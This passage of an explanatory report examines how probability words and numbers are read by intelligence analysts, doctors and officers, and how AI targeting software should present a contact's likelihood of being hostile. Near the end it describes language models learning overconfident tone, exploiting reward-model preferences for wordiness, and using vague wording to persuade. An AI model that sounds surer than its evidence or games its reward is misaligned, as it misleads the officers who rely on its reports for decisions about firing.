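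Speech doesn't necessarily save time. People read aloud at an average of 183 words a minute, according to Brysbaert, so the recommendation for 7031 would take 39 seconds to hear. *A Lingering Question Addressed* cites studies in which listeners understood speech well at up to 275 words a minute, and at that speed the recommendation would take 26 seconds. But a listener can't skip ahead or glance back as a reader can. A spoken alert of a few words, with the full text on the screen for later, would avoid much of this difficulty.

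### Seconds, minutes and days

Map displays also require reading. *Building Situation Awareness*, by Winters, Hildebrand and colleagues, describes how Navy operators often select one track after another and read the text attached to each. If an officer would otherwise need three minutes to collect the facts about 7031 from several screens, a 30-second summary saves two and a half minutes, but checking every statement against its source would take up most of the time saved. A summary saves the most time when the facts are scattered but easy to verify, and saves none when they are already on the map.

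An officer with only seconds to decide can use a colour, a sound or a few words, and has to rely on what he or she already understands about the contact. If a paragraph had arrived half a minute before the captain of the *Vincennes* decided to fire, he would have needed all of that time to read it.

Flight 655 was in the air for seven minutes, however, and a short paragraph early in the flight could have left time for checks. Officers who tested the Navy's prototype after the *Vincennes* incident found its evidence lists helpful when they had time to use them. For decisions that take minutes, software should therefore produce its text early, keep it short, and clearly mark anything that has changed since the officer last read it.

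When staff have days to plan a strike, reading speed is hardly a constraint. A 2,000-word file on one target takes about eight and a half minutes to read. An analyst, a lawyer and a commander can each read it, ask questions and send it back for more work. Prose therefore suits this kind of planning much better than it suits air defence.

A long target list can make planning rushed again. Twenty people working eight hours a day for five days have 800 hours between them, which is enough to spend eight hours on each of 100 targets but less than ten minutes on each of 5,000.

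## What readers take "likely" and "possible" to mean

An analyst with eight hours to study one target file may still misjudge what the writer meant by "likely". In March 1951 American intelligence officials warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board behind the warning, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance, as he recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay for the CIA's in-house journal.

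Kent tried to fix the problem by assigning odds to phrases. He started with 11, but decided the evidence was too rough for such fine distinctions and that readers would miss them anyway. His second scale had five phrases: "almost certain" (about 93%), "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%). He gave "possible" no number. He wanted analysts to save it for events that might matter but whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to strengthen it with a word like "serious".

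Photo-interpreters already wrote "probable" where Kent would have written "almost certain", and "possible" where he would have written "probable". "Possible" could therefore have two meanings in a target file that combined imagery reports with other intelligence.

The journal also printed a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, asked them what odds each phrase conveyed. These are some of the analysts' answers:

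| Phrase | Most common answer | Share within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% |
| Could | 50% | 60% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

The policy officers assigned lower odds to some phrases than did the analysts who write such phrases for them. For "highly likely", the officers' most common answer was 80%, while the analysts' was 90%.

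By this measure, "probably hostile" is one of the clearer parts of the written recommendation for contact 7031. The warning that a delay "could expose friendly forces to attack" is much vaguer, although it is the main argument for acting quickly.

### The American scale

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, now requires analysts to choose from a fixed list. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, gives each phrase a range:

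| Phrase | Alternative | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The list does not include "possible". Contact 7031, with a score of 0.71, is "likely" hostile, and so is a contact with a score of 0.56 or 0.79. The chance that 7031 is inside the civilian corridor is 20%, which is the boundary between "unlikely" and "very unlikely", so a writer could use either term.

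The ranges also don't match the thresholds for a strike. "Very likely" covers probabilities both above and below 0.91, the threshold for a commander especially wary of hitting an airliner.

Allies use other scales. NATO's 2016 standard has five phrases, and its "likely" covers 60% to 90%. An 85% chance is therefore "likely" in a NATO report and "very likely" in an American one.

### Likelihood and confidence

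Directive 203 also separates likelihood from *analytic confidence*, which is how well founded an analyst thinks a judgement is, based on factors including the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A reader could easily take "high confidence" to mean "very likely", but an analyst can be highly confident that the chance of something is only 50%, as with a coin toss.

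Suppose two officers each put the chance that 7031 is hostile at 70%. The first has followed the aircraft for a long time, compared it with the civilian flight plans and called it on the radio. The second has only a rough idea of how many aircraft in the area are hostile. If both had to decide immediately, they should decide the same way, because the threshold rule uses only the probability and how bad each of the two errors would be.

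The second officer, however, can still learn a great deal from a quick check. Suppose the aircraft is either hostile or an airliner, and that 90% of airliners match a flight plan but only 5% of hostile aircraft appear to. Then:

chance of hostile after a match = (0.70 × 0.05) / (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 0.11

chance of hostile after no match = (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10) = 0.96

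One check would move the second officer's estimate from 70% to either 11% or 96%. The first officer has already made that check and has less reason to expect a large change. Low confidence is therefore a reason to look for more information if there is time, but it doesn't mean the 70% should be lower.

Readers can't tell from "likely hostile" or a score of 0.71 which officer's position they are in. The directive's remedy is to explain the causes of uncertainty and, where appropriate, what would change the judgement. For 7031, an analyst could write, "Nobody has checked the flight plans. A match would make it very unlikely that the aircraft is hostile." This is more useful than "moderate confidence" and would be hard to show on a map.

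### Printing the number beside the word

An official scale helps only if readers know it or can see it. In a study by Budescu and colleagues, people reading sentences from climate reports clicked on a link to the official ranges only one time in eight. Answers agreed with the official meaning 27% of the time when the ranges were behind the link and 40% when they were in the sentence itself.

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), who report those figures in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar test with Directive 203. They gave 924 members of the public eight sentences from US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". People gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the writer meant, along with their best estimate. The researchers compared each person's range with the official one by dividing the overlap between the two ranges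 by the total width they covered. Someone who read "very unlikely" as 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%, would score 10/19, or 53%.

| What people saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase alone | 32% | 59% |
| A link to a table of ranges | 39% | 64% |
| The range in a box when the mouse was over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
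| The range in brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people who could open the table or the box did so. Designers of a targeting display should therefore show the number without requiring a click.

The overlap measure understates how well readers understand the terms, because it penalises narrow ranges. Someone who reads "likely" as 60–70% is entirely within the official range but scores only 40%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, corrected for this and found that brackets still helped.

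Mandel and Irwin also tested whether the word adds anything when the number is also given. They showed NATO's scale to 1,202 people in Canada and the United States, leaving out the percentages for some of them. Each person then read one invented forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or, in other versions, die. The forecast contained a phrase ("likely" or "unlikely"), the matching percentage range, or both. Among people who had seen the full scale, best estimates fell inside NATO's range 40% of the time with the phrase alone and 69% of the time with the range, whether or not the phrase was included.

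Many people did not seem to turn the phrase into a probability. Of those who saw only a phrase, 37% answered within one percentage point of 50%, compared with 9% of those who saw the phrase and the range and 6% of those who saw only the range. A display that relies on "likely" alone may therefore leave some readers knowing little more than that the matter is uncertain.

Even with a range such as "60%–90%" in front of them, about 31% of people gave a best estimate outside it. Carelessness may explain part of this, since the participants were online panel members rewarded for completing the survey. Carelessness probably also explains some of the disagreement in the phrase-only group, so the experiment may exaggerate how badly an attentive officer would misread "likely".

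Another approach is to fit the official ranges to the way people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from readers' own interpretations, and people understood them better than the official ones. Agreement was still far from complete, because no single range can fit readers who interpret the same word differently.

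### How the sentence changes the phrase

A reader's estimate can also depend on what the phrase describes. Dhami and Mandel's 2022 review, *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, describes research on intelligence forecasts in which people gave low-probability phrases higher numbers when the phrases referred to a failure than when they referred to a success. The pattern was reversed for high-probability phrases. Mandel and Irwin found no difference between forecasts of survival and forecasts of death, so the effect doesn't occur with every phrase in every setting.

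The choice of phrase also affects whether readers think of reasons for or against a claim. In an experiment that Wintle and colleagues cite, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it was described as having "some possibility" of working as when its effectiveness was described as "quite uncertain", although another group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. A language model could write that there is "some possibility" that 7031 is an airliner, or that it is "quite uncertain" whether it is one. An officer who reads the first version is more likely to think of reasons to check, even though neither is false.

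*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that probability phrases conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers did the reverse. "Unlikely to be an airliner" can therefore suggest an action, as a command display does, even when the sentence contains no order.

### The dispute over numbers

Dhami and Mandel (2021), in *Words or numbers?*, argue that intelligence agencies should reconsider their reliance on phrases such as "likely". They accept that analysts find numbers harder to produce and that readers with weak mathematics may misunderstand them, but they think training can reduce these problems, whereas the phrases are inherently vague.

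The best evidence that precise numbers contain useful information comes from *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues. They rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to broad categories like those that common phrases express, including the phrases recommended to intelligence analysts. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

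If someone replaces a well-calibrated forecast *p* with *q*, the expected Brier score gets worse by (*p* − *q*)². Replacing 0.79 with 0.675, the middle of "likely", adds 0.013 to an expected score of 0.166, making it about 8% worse. Near a threshold, a small change can reverse the decision. A contact at 0.94 passes the threshold of 0.91, but it would fail if 0.94 were replaced with 0.875, the middle of "very likely".

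Critics object that such precision is false. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, says that very few of them used the directive's scale. The contributor thinks the scale makes analysts draw needlessly fine distinctions, and that no person or language model can forecast human behaviour that finely. The tournament result answers part of this objection well, because rounding would not have reduced accuracy if the finer distinctions had been meaningless. The objection is stronger when an officer has no track record with that kind of judgement, such as guessing what a pilot intends.

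A related fear is that commanders will find "65%" more scientific than "likely" and take bolder risks. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on national security professionals, most of them American officers at about the rank of colonel. A working paper on the same experiments, *It Matters Whether Probabilities are Expressed in Numbers Versus Words* (2016), gives the details. The first group, of 208 people, read about a hostage rescue in Syria, a drone strike in Yemen and support for local forces in Afghanistan. Half saw probabilities as phrases and half saw them as percentages. They rated their support for acting, their support for waiting for more information, and their confidence, each on a scale of 1 to 7.

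Percentages did not make the officials bolder. In the first group, support for waiting rose by 0.32 points, while support for acting fell by 0.14, too little to rule out chance. A second group of 199 read only the hostage scenario, and the effects were larger:

| Second group | Phrases | Percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Support for acting | 5.33 | 4.52 |
| Support for waiting | 3.14 | 4.11 |

Confidence did not consistently change in either group.

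This is strong evidence against the fear that numbers lead to bolder decisions, but the numerical format may not be what made the officials more cautious. The experimenters translated "likely" as 65%, while the people in Wintle and colleagues' study put it at about 73% on average. If the officials also read "likely" as more than 65%, those who saw the percentage were considering worse odds than those who saw the word. Greater caution is also not always better, because an officer who waits for more information about an approaching aircraft could make the same mistake as the captain of the *Stark*.

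In the second experiment, the officials in the first group judged 40 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered with percentages had Brier scores 13% worse than those who chose phrases, partly because they gave too many extreme answers. Among people who scored better than the median, the gap was only 3% and could have been due to chance.

Friedman and colleagues suspected that training could correct the problem. In a later study of 1,894 national security officials, *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

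Numbers can therefore help the person who reads an estimate while causing difficulty for the person who makes it. A tested classifier avoids that difficulty because its output is already a number, so replacing 0.71 with "likely" only discards information.

### When a language model chooses the phrase

A language model in targeting software has to interpret the wording of the reports it receives before writing its own. A photo-interpreter might use "possible" for the most reasonable identification. An intelligence report might be rated "possibly true", the third of six grades. A writer following Kent might use "possible" when nobody knows the odds. If the model condenses three such reports into one sentence with one "possible", the officer can't tell what the word meant in each report.

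Developers can test a model for this the way researchers test people, by giving it the same phrases in different sentences and asking what probability each phrase conveys. Matching the average human reader would still not solve the problem, because readers differ. In Wintle and colleagues' study, best estimates for "likely" had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. If those estimates followed a bell curve, about a third of readers would be more than 13 points away from a model that always used "likely" to mean 73%.

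According to Dhami and Mandel's review, people combining two numerical forecasts tended to average them, but they tended to treat each verbal forecast as further evidence and so reached more extreme conclusions. An officer who reads two statements that 7031 is "likely" hostile might therefore conclude that it is "very likely" hostile, even if a language model drew both from the same radar track.

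The model's instructions can also affect its wording. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024) report two experiments in which people communicated numerical estimates. In one, academic researchers reported findings to government policymakers. People used vague language strategically when they wanted to persuade. A model that has learned from human writing may do the same when an officer asks it to argue that 7031 is hostile, although these experiments tested only people. Developers could have ordinary software, instead of the model, state the probability by copying the classifier's score and printing "likely (71%)" beside the text.

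## Hedging in radiology reports

Hospitals have struggled with words such as "likely" for decades. A radiologist examines a scan and writes a report for the referring doctor, who requested the scan. The report includes an *impression*, a short statement of what the radiologist thinks the scan shows. The referring doctor then decides whether to treat the patient, order another test or do nothing. Like the referring doctor, an officer who reads a written recommendation about contact 7031 acts on someone else's reading of the sensor data.

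Small changes in wording can lead to different care. MIT News' *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists' diagnostic reports* gives the example of a chest X-ray. After "possible pneumonia" a doctor orders another scan, but after "likely pneumonia" the doctor also prescribes antibiotics.

Wording that avoids a definite statement is called *hedging*. Some hedges express real doubt about an ambiguous image, and others mainly protect the writer.

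### What doctors take the phrases to mean

In a survey published by Khorasani and colleagues in 2003, doctors ranked 15 common phrases from most to least certain. Radiologists and referring doctors agreed poorly on the order, according to *Communication in radiology*. *Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology to Convey Diagnostic Certainty* reports that radiologists agreed most about "diagnostic of" and "unlikely".

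Lakhani, Sundaram and colleagues, in *How certain are radiologists*, suspected that ranking so many phrases was too hard, so they tried an easier task. They asked radiologists at a large teaching hospital to place each of 26 phrases on a scale from 1 (a chance below 10%) to 5 (above 90%), with 3 standing for about 50%. About half of those invited answered, 54 in all. These are some of the results:

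| Phrase | Average level | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic of | 4.95 | 0.21 |
| Consistent with | 4.60 | 0.66 |
| Likely | 3.67 | 0.52 |
| May represent | 3.07 | 0.46 |
| Not excluded | 1.56 | 0.74 |
| Very unlikely | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Lakhani and colleagues concluded that radiologists are fairly consistent. "Not excluded" had the widest spread of all 26 phrases. On average, radiologists put it between "below 10%" and "about 25%".

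*Radiologist Preferences, Agreement, and Variability in Phrases Used to Convey Diagnostic Certainty* (2019), a survey at another teaching hospital, seems to contradict this. It asked 239 radiologists which phrases they preferred for each of six levels of certainty, and 142 responded. The most popular phrase for complete confidence was "consistent with", but only 45% chose it. Agreement was 0.217 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

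Both results can be true. The radiologists surveyed by Lakhani and colleagues put ten different phrases at the highest level, so two radiologists can write different phrases and mean the same thing. Disagreement about which phrase to write doesn't show that readers misunderstand the phrases.

In *Are We Speaking the Same Language?* (2021), Grant, O'Reilly and colleagues asked 32 radiologists and 42 emergency doctors to interpret 18 phrases. The two groups differed significantly on only one, "compatible with", which radiologists took to mean a higher probability than the emergency doctors did. With 18 comparisons, one such difference could easily be due to chance, but *Multicenter survey clarifying phrases in emergency radiology reports* (2022), which covered seven American teaching hospitals, found a difference for the same phrase.

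That second survey also found that individual answers varied widely within both groups, though the averages were close. One radiologist writes each report and one doctor acts on it, so a patient can still be harmed if those two read a phrase very differently. Readers outside medicine may differ from radiologists even more. *For the patient's sake, radiology reports must be clear* (Ridley, 2016) describes a survey in which patients and radiologists gave significantly different ratings to eight of ten phrases about the chance of cancer.

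The phrase "consistent with" is a particular problem for targeting. The written recommendation for contact 7031 describes the aircraft's descent as "consistent with the start of an attack". In ordinary English, this means only that an attacking aircraft might descend. An airliner coming in to land might do the same. Most radiologists take the phrase to mean a chance above 90%, and an officer who read it that way would greatly overestimate what the descent shows.

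### Checking hedges against outcomes

In *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues (2026) checked how often patients had the disease after each kind of wording, whereas surveys show what doctors think the phrases mean. They used 983 reports on patients with suspected appendicitis at a hospital in Bangkok. One radiologist, who did not know the outcomes, sorted the reports by the wording of the impression. The outcomes came from surgery, laboratory results and final diagnoses.

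| Wording of the impression | Reports | Patients with appendicitis |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, such as "no evidence of appendicitis" | 479 | 0.8% |
| Indeterminate, such as "possible" or "cannot be excluded" | 152 | 35.5% |
| Positive, such as "likely" or "consistent with appendicitis" | 352 | 95.2% |

Specialists writing in prose can therefore separate positive from negative cases very well. The hedged reports are the weak point, because a surgeon can do little with a chance of about one in three.

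Two other radiologists then reread the hedged reports, without looking at the scans, to work out what each writer had meant. They concluded that in 33 of the 152 reports, the radiologist had meant "no appendicitis". Only one of those 33 patients had it. In one of these reports, the radiologist had described a slightly enlarged appendix and added that appendicitis "cannot be excluded". The hedge obscured a correct opinion, which another specialist could work out from the rest of the text but a surgeon in a hurry might have missed.

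The researchers excluded reports in which the radiologist could not see the appendix, so the results probably overstate how informative the wording is in the hardest cases.

They also tested a fixed rule that assigned each patient to a category based on the diameter of the appendix and three signs of inflammation. The rule left 28% or 46% of patients in the two middle categories, "possible" and "probable", depending on the diameter cutoff, while the radiologists had hedged in only 15.5% of their reports. Using fixed criteria to make a judgement is riskier than using fixed words to report it. For example, the Tornado met the Patriot software's criteria for a missile.

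### Fixed lists of phrases

The best-known attempt to fix the words began at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Panicek and Hricak, in *How sure are you, doctor?*, describe a list that they developed in 2009 and include in every radiology report, so that readers don't have to look it up. Lakhani and colleagues reproduce it:

| Phrase | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Consistent with | Above 90% |
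| Suspicious for, or probable | About 75% |
| Possible | About 50% |
| Less likely | About 25% |
| Unlikely | Below 10% |

The hospital introduced the list over five years, and according to *Communication in radiology* its doctors came to approve of it and use it widely. In February 2026 *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication* adapted and translated it as part of a standard report for cancer scans.

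Voluntary lists have spread more slowly. When 12 radiologists at an American teaching hospital volunteered to try one, the share of their certainty phrases that were recommended ones rose only from 80% to 86%. At an academic health system where radiologists could add a certainty scale to the end of a report, about 4% of abdominal reports with certainty phrases included the scale after one month and 40% after two years. Some radiologists used it far more than others.

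Lists of certainty terms also conflict. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* (Waite, Brady and colleagues, 2026) describes a "2025 Certainty Scale" that an expert panel of the American College of Radiology has proposed. On this scale "very likely" means more than 95%, while on the American intelligence scale it means 80% to 95%. A targeting system that used one profession's terms could mislead readers trained in another.

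Even a well-understood number may not help a doctor decide what to do. Westafer and Walsh studied how doctors respond to radiology reports that are uncertain about blood clots in the lungs. Many doctors liked the idea of standard wording, but most resisted percentages, and many said a percentage left them without a clear course of action. Most had no organised approach to uncertain reports and often treated the patient for a clot without further tests.

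Hospitals have also replaced free text with structured reports, which have fixed headings or menus. Vargas (2015), in *US perspective*, summarises several studies with good results. Radiologists and referring doctors were more satisfied with structured reports on body scans than with free text. Doctors who read heart scans also agreed more closely on the number of narrowed arteries when the software required them to state which ones were narrowed. These findings don't show that treatment improved, but a required field makes an omission easier to see.

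### Categories with actions attached

Breast imaging went further. In the late 1980s vague wording was common in mammogram reports, and in 1992 the American College of Radiology published the first version of its Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). Each report assigns the patient to a category. The American College of Radiology's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) gives a chance of cancer and a next step for each:

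| Category | Chance of cancer | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Incomplete | None given | More images, or comparison with earlier ones |
| 1: Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2: Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3: Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Another examination in six months, or continued surveillance |
| 4A: Low suspicion | Above 2%, up to 10% | Biopsy |
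| 4B: Moderate suspicion | Above 10%, up to 50% | Biopsy |
| 4C: High suspicion | Above 50%, below 95% | Biopsy |
| 5: Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |
| 6: Cancer proven by biopsy | Not applicable | Treatment, usually surgery |

In radiology reports, the otherwise vague phrase "probably benign" means that the chance of cancer is no more than 2% and that the patient should return in six months.

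Kaplan and Aydemir (2026), in *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?*, note that a 1999 American regulation required a final category in every mammogram report. Adoption therefore did not depend on persuasion. The regulator requires the category to be stated in words, as the American College of Radiology's *Mammography FAQ* (2024) explains. A radiologist may add the number but not use it alone.

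The boundary at 2% also makes a value judgement explicit. By the threshold rule in section 2, a biopsy is worthwhile at a 2% chance of cancer if missing a cancer is 49 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because 1 / (1 + 49) = 0.02. The real ratio is more complicated, since a cancer in a category 3 patient is usually diagnosed late rather than missed permanently. Still, doctors can see the boundary and argue about it, which they can't do with "cannot exclude cancer".

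Actual cancer rates don't always fall within the stated ranges. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites follow-up data in which 0.39% of category 3 findings proved to be cancer within two years, and a hospital where about 8.8% of category 4A findings did, both within the official ranges. But a meta-analysis cited in *Refining the assessment of BI-RADS 4 lesions on breast magnetic resonance imaging* found rates from 2.5% to 18.3% for 4A. In *Correlation Between BI-RADS 4 Subcategories and Histopathological Outcomes in Mexican Women*, 21 of 30 findings in 4B (70%) were cancer, above the official maximum of 50%.

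In that Mexican group the rate still rose from 4A to 4C, so the categories discriminated better than they were calibrated. The error in 4B would not have changed the next step, because every category 4 finding leads to a biopsy. Errors matter more near 2%, where the next step changes.

### Defensive hedges and their cost

Radiologists also hedge because they fear being sued. The Health Care Blog's *The Radiology Report* (2016) mocks the warning that a small lung clot "is not entirely excluded with absolute certainty". No scan could exclude one with absolute certainty, so the warning is useless because it applies to every patient. The post also discusses "MRI may be considered if clinically indicated", written about a small pancreatic cyst that is probably harmless. A doctor can't tell from this phrase whether to order the MRI.

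Radiologists also often add "clinical correlation recommended", which means the referring doctor should compare the scan with the patient's symptoms. In the survey at seven hospitals, radiologists found this phrase more useful than emergency doctors did. Emergency doctors wanted reports to recommend a next step.

Waite and colleagues show how a category can replace a defensive hedge. A radiologist who finds a simple 4 cm ovarian cyst in a postmenopausal woman could add "cancer cannot be excluded". Under a system modelled on BI-RADS, the radiologist would instead call the cyst almost certainly benign, with less than a 0.5% risk of important cancer. If the hedge prompted follow-up scans for 1,000 such women, fewer than five would have an important cancer.

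Few hard figures exist on how many tests hedges cause. Waite and colleagues cite a study in which doctors ordered 38% of CT scans of injured patients defensively, out of fear of liability. Those scans changed the care of only 2.2% of the patients who had them. The doctors were not responding to a radiologist's hedge, though, so the figures show only how wasteful defensive medicine can be. Hedging can also cause a different problem, because some doctors in Westafer and Walsh's study responded to uncertain reports by treating the patient without more tests.

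A language model can learn defensive phrases from reports even though it has no career to protect, and its developers may add warnings to limit their own liability. If every recommendation ends with "the commander should consider all available information", officers will soon stop reading the warning.

### Drafts by language models

Language models can now draft radiology reports from images. *UR²-MLLM* (2026) examines the hedges in one such model's reports. After its full training, the model overused the most common hedges and used moderately common ones sparingly. When the researchers removed one of the training rewards, the hedges became more varied, but the model still overused the most common ones.

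If a model writes "likely" where a radiologist would have chosen among "probably", "may represent" and "not excluded", the reader can't tell strong suspicions from weak ones, even if the draft contains plenty of hedges.

Language models can also sound too sure. Wang, a researcher on the work that MIT describes, said in April 2025 that they often use words like "certainly", which discourages people from checking their statements. Wang was describing models in general, and newer ones may behave differently.

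Software might be able to catch some of these changes. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) uses language models to compare hedges in pairs, ranks the hedges by certainty, and converts the ranking into probabilities. Developers could run the same procedure on an analyst's report and on a model's summary of it, then flag any finding whose probability changed.

Such a check should allow for ordinary disagreement about what words mean. According to MIT, Wang's team represents each phrase as a range of probabilities, some more likely than others, based on surveys of radiologists, and objects to giving each phrase a single number. With ranges, the check would accept a summary that changed "likely" to "probably" but reject one that changed "not excluded" to "likely".

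AuntMinnie's *Rubric safeguards patient-friendly AI-generated imaging reports* describes a scoring guide, published in September 2026, that people can use to grade patient-friendly AI-written versions of imaging reports. Graders rate certainty along with clarity, content, tone and length. Radiologists and lay people agreed closely on whether a report was safe overall, but the guide needs more testing before hospitals use it.

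A stronger test would compare the wording with outcomes, as the appendicitis study did for human radiologists. If patients whose drafts contain "likely" have the disease no more often than those whose drafts contain "possible", the choice of hedge doesn't reflect how probable the disease is.

### How far the comparison holds

Radiologists can often find out whether they were right, because a biopsy or an operation shows what the object on the scan was. Hospitals can then compare each category's stated range with the actual results. But a strike may destroy the evidence, and nobody may ever identify an aircraft that an officer let pass. Armed forces can test categories in exercises, but the ranges may not hold in a war, where hostile aircraft may be more or less common than in the exercises.

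Tumours also don't adapt to the BI-RADS criteria, whereas an enemy can adapt to a targeting system's categories. A pilot who learns that aircraft inside a civilian corridor usually end up in a low category can fly there on purpose. A probability range that was accurate last month could therefore be badly wrong today, and officers would need to know when someone last checked it.

Doctors can usually talk to each other before acting. Waite and colleagues cite a review of 100 surgical patients in which radiologists met the surgeons in person. The meetings changed the surgeons' diagnosis or plan in 43% of cases, although the written reports already contained all the necessary information. Staff planning a strike over several days can talk to an analyst in the same way, but a ship's captain with half a minute to decide usually can't.

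These differences make it harder to trust the percentages in a targeting category, but they don't weaken the case for stating a range and a next step together. For contact 7031, an officer might see "Incomplete: compare with civilian flight plans and call by radio" beside the score of 0.71. That is more useful than "probably hostile" because it shows the officer that the assessment isn't finished and what to do next.

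Under BI-RADS, even a 95% chance of cancer leads to a biopsy, and treatment waits for the result. A high hostile score could likewise lead to another check before anyone proposes a strike, if there is time. Without that check, the category has to lead straight to a decision about firing, and an error in the probability range assigned to it becomes much more dangerous.

A category with an action attached is partly a command display, so officers also need a way to depart from that action. Kaplan and Aydemir report that the 2025 version of BI-RADS separates the assessment from the management of the patient. A radiologist can then recommend an unusual next step without changing the category to justify it. An officer could similarly hold fire on a contact in the highest category and record the reason, without having to claim that the contact looked less hostile.

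Keeping that record could pressure officers to agree with the software, because they may expect investigators to ask why they overruled it. In research that Waite and colleagues cite, radiologists made more errors when an AI system gave them wrong results, but the effect was smaller when they believed the AI's output would be deleted from the patient's file.

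## Whether a language model's prose separates strong recommendations from weak ones

An officer reading a written recommendation without a score has to judge its strength from the wording. This works only if the language model's wording is more cautious when the model is more likely to be wrong. Researchers test this by comparing how confident the wording sounds with other signs of the model's confidence, and with how often its answers are right.

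### Four signs of confidence

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. Before each one, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose an officer asks whether contact 7031 is hostile or civilian, and the model gives "hostile" a probability of 0.62. Software can record that number as a sign of confidence if the company that runs the model releases it, but *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies often restrict access.

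The software can also ask the model the same question ten times. Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the answers vary. If seven of the ten answers are "hostile", the agreement is 70%. This works with any model but takes ten times as much computing.

The officer can also ask the model for a confidence level, and it may output "90%". The model generates that figure token by token like any other text, so it won't necessarily match the 62% or the 70%. The last sign of a recommendation's strength is its tone, as in the phrase "clear pattern of hostile behaviour" for 7031.

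All four describe how strongly the model favors an answer, given its input. If the radar reports the wrong position for the aircraft, all ten answers may repeat the mistake.

Different signs of a model's confidence can also give different results. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The tone of the reasoning followed the token probabilities fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.63 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), but it hardly followed the agreement across repeated samples, where the correlation was 0.10.

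### Why the tone comes apart from the rest

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they like better. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model until its answers score well. If people tend to pick the longer or more assured answer without checking which one is right, the language model learns to write that kind of answer.

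Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues suggest this as one reason why explanations sound surer than the model's internal probabilities, but they did not test it (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024). The reward model can also add distortions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) warns that language models can learn to exploit features such as wordiness, which a reward model scores more highly than people do.

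Steyvers and colleagues also suggest that it matters whether a model writes its conclusion or its reasons first. Once a model has written "Contact 7031 is probably hostile", the words it generates next fit that opening, so the reasons may be one-sided even if the choice between "hostile" and "civilian" was close. Asking for the evidence before the conclusion might reduce this effect, though Steyvers and colleagues did not test this.

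Training on questions with known answers can cause overconfidence too. If a model earns a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, it loses nothing by guessing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) explains that such rewards often worsen a model's calibration.

### One hundred recommendations

Prose that sounds equally confident about every recommendation could make the weak ones harder to spot. Suppose officers review 100 recommendations, of which 70 are sound and 30 are unsound. One group sees them with scores, and another reads them in uniformly confident prose.

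| | With scores | With uniformly assured prose |
|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendations accepted | 90% (63 of 70) | 92% (about 64 of 70) |
| Unsound recommendations accepted | 50% (15 of 30) | 80% (24 of 30) |
| Right decisions out of 100 | 78 | about 70 |
| d-prime | 1.28 | 0.56 |

The last row measures discrimination:

d-prime = z(share of sound ones accepted) − z(share of unsound ones accepted)

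Here *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50% and 1.28 for 90%, so the group with scores has a d-prime of 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. The group with prose has a d-prime of 1.41 − 0.84, or about 0.56 when calculated from the unrounded values. A reader who accepts sound and unsound recommendations equally often has a d-prime of 0.

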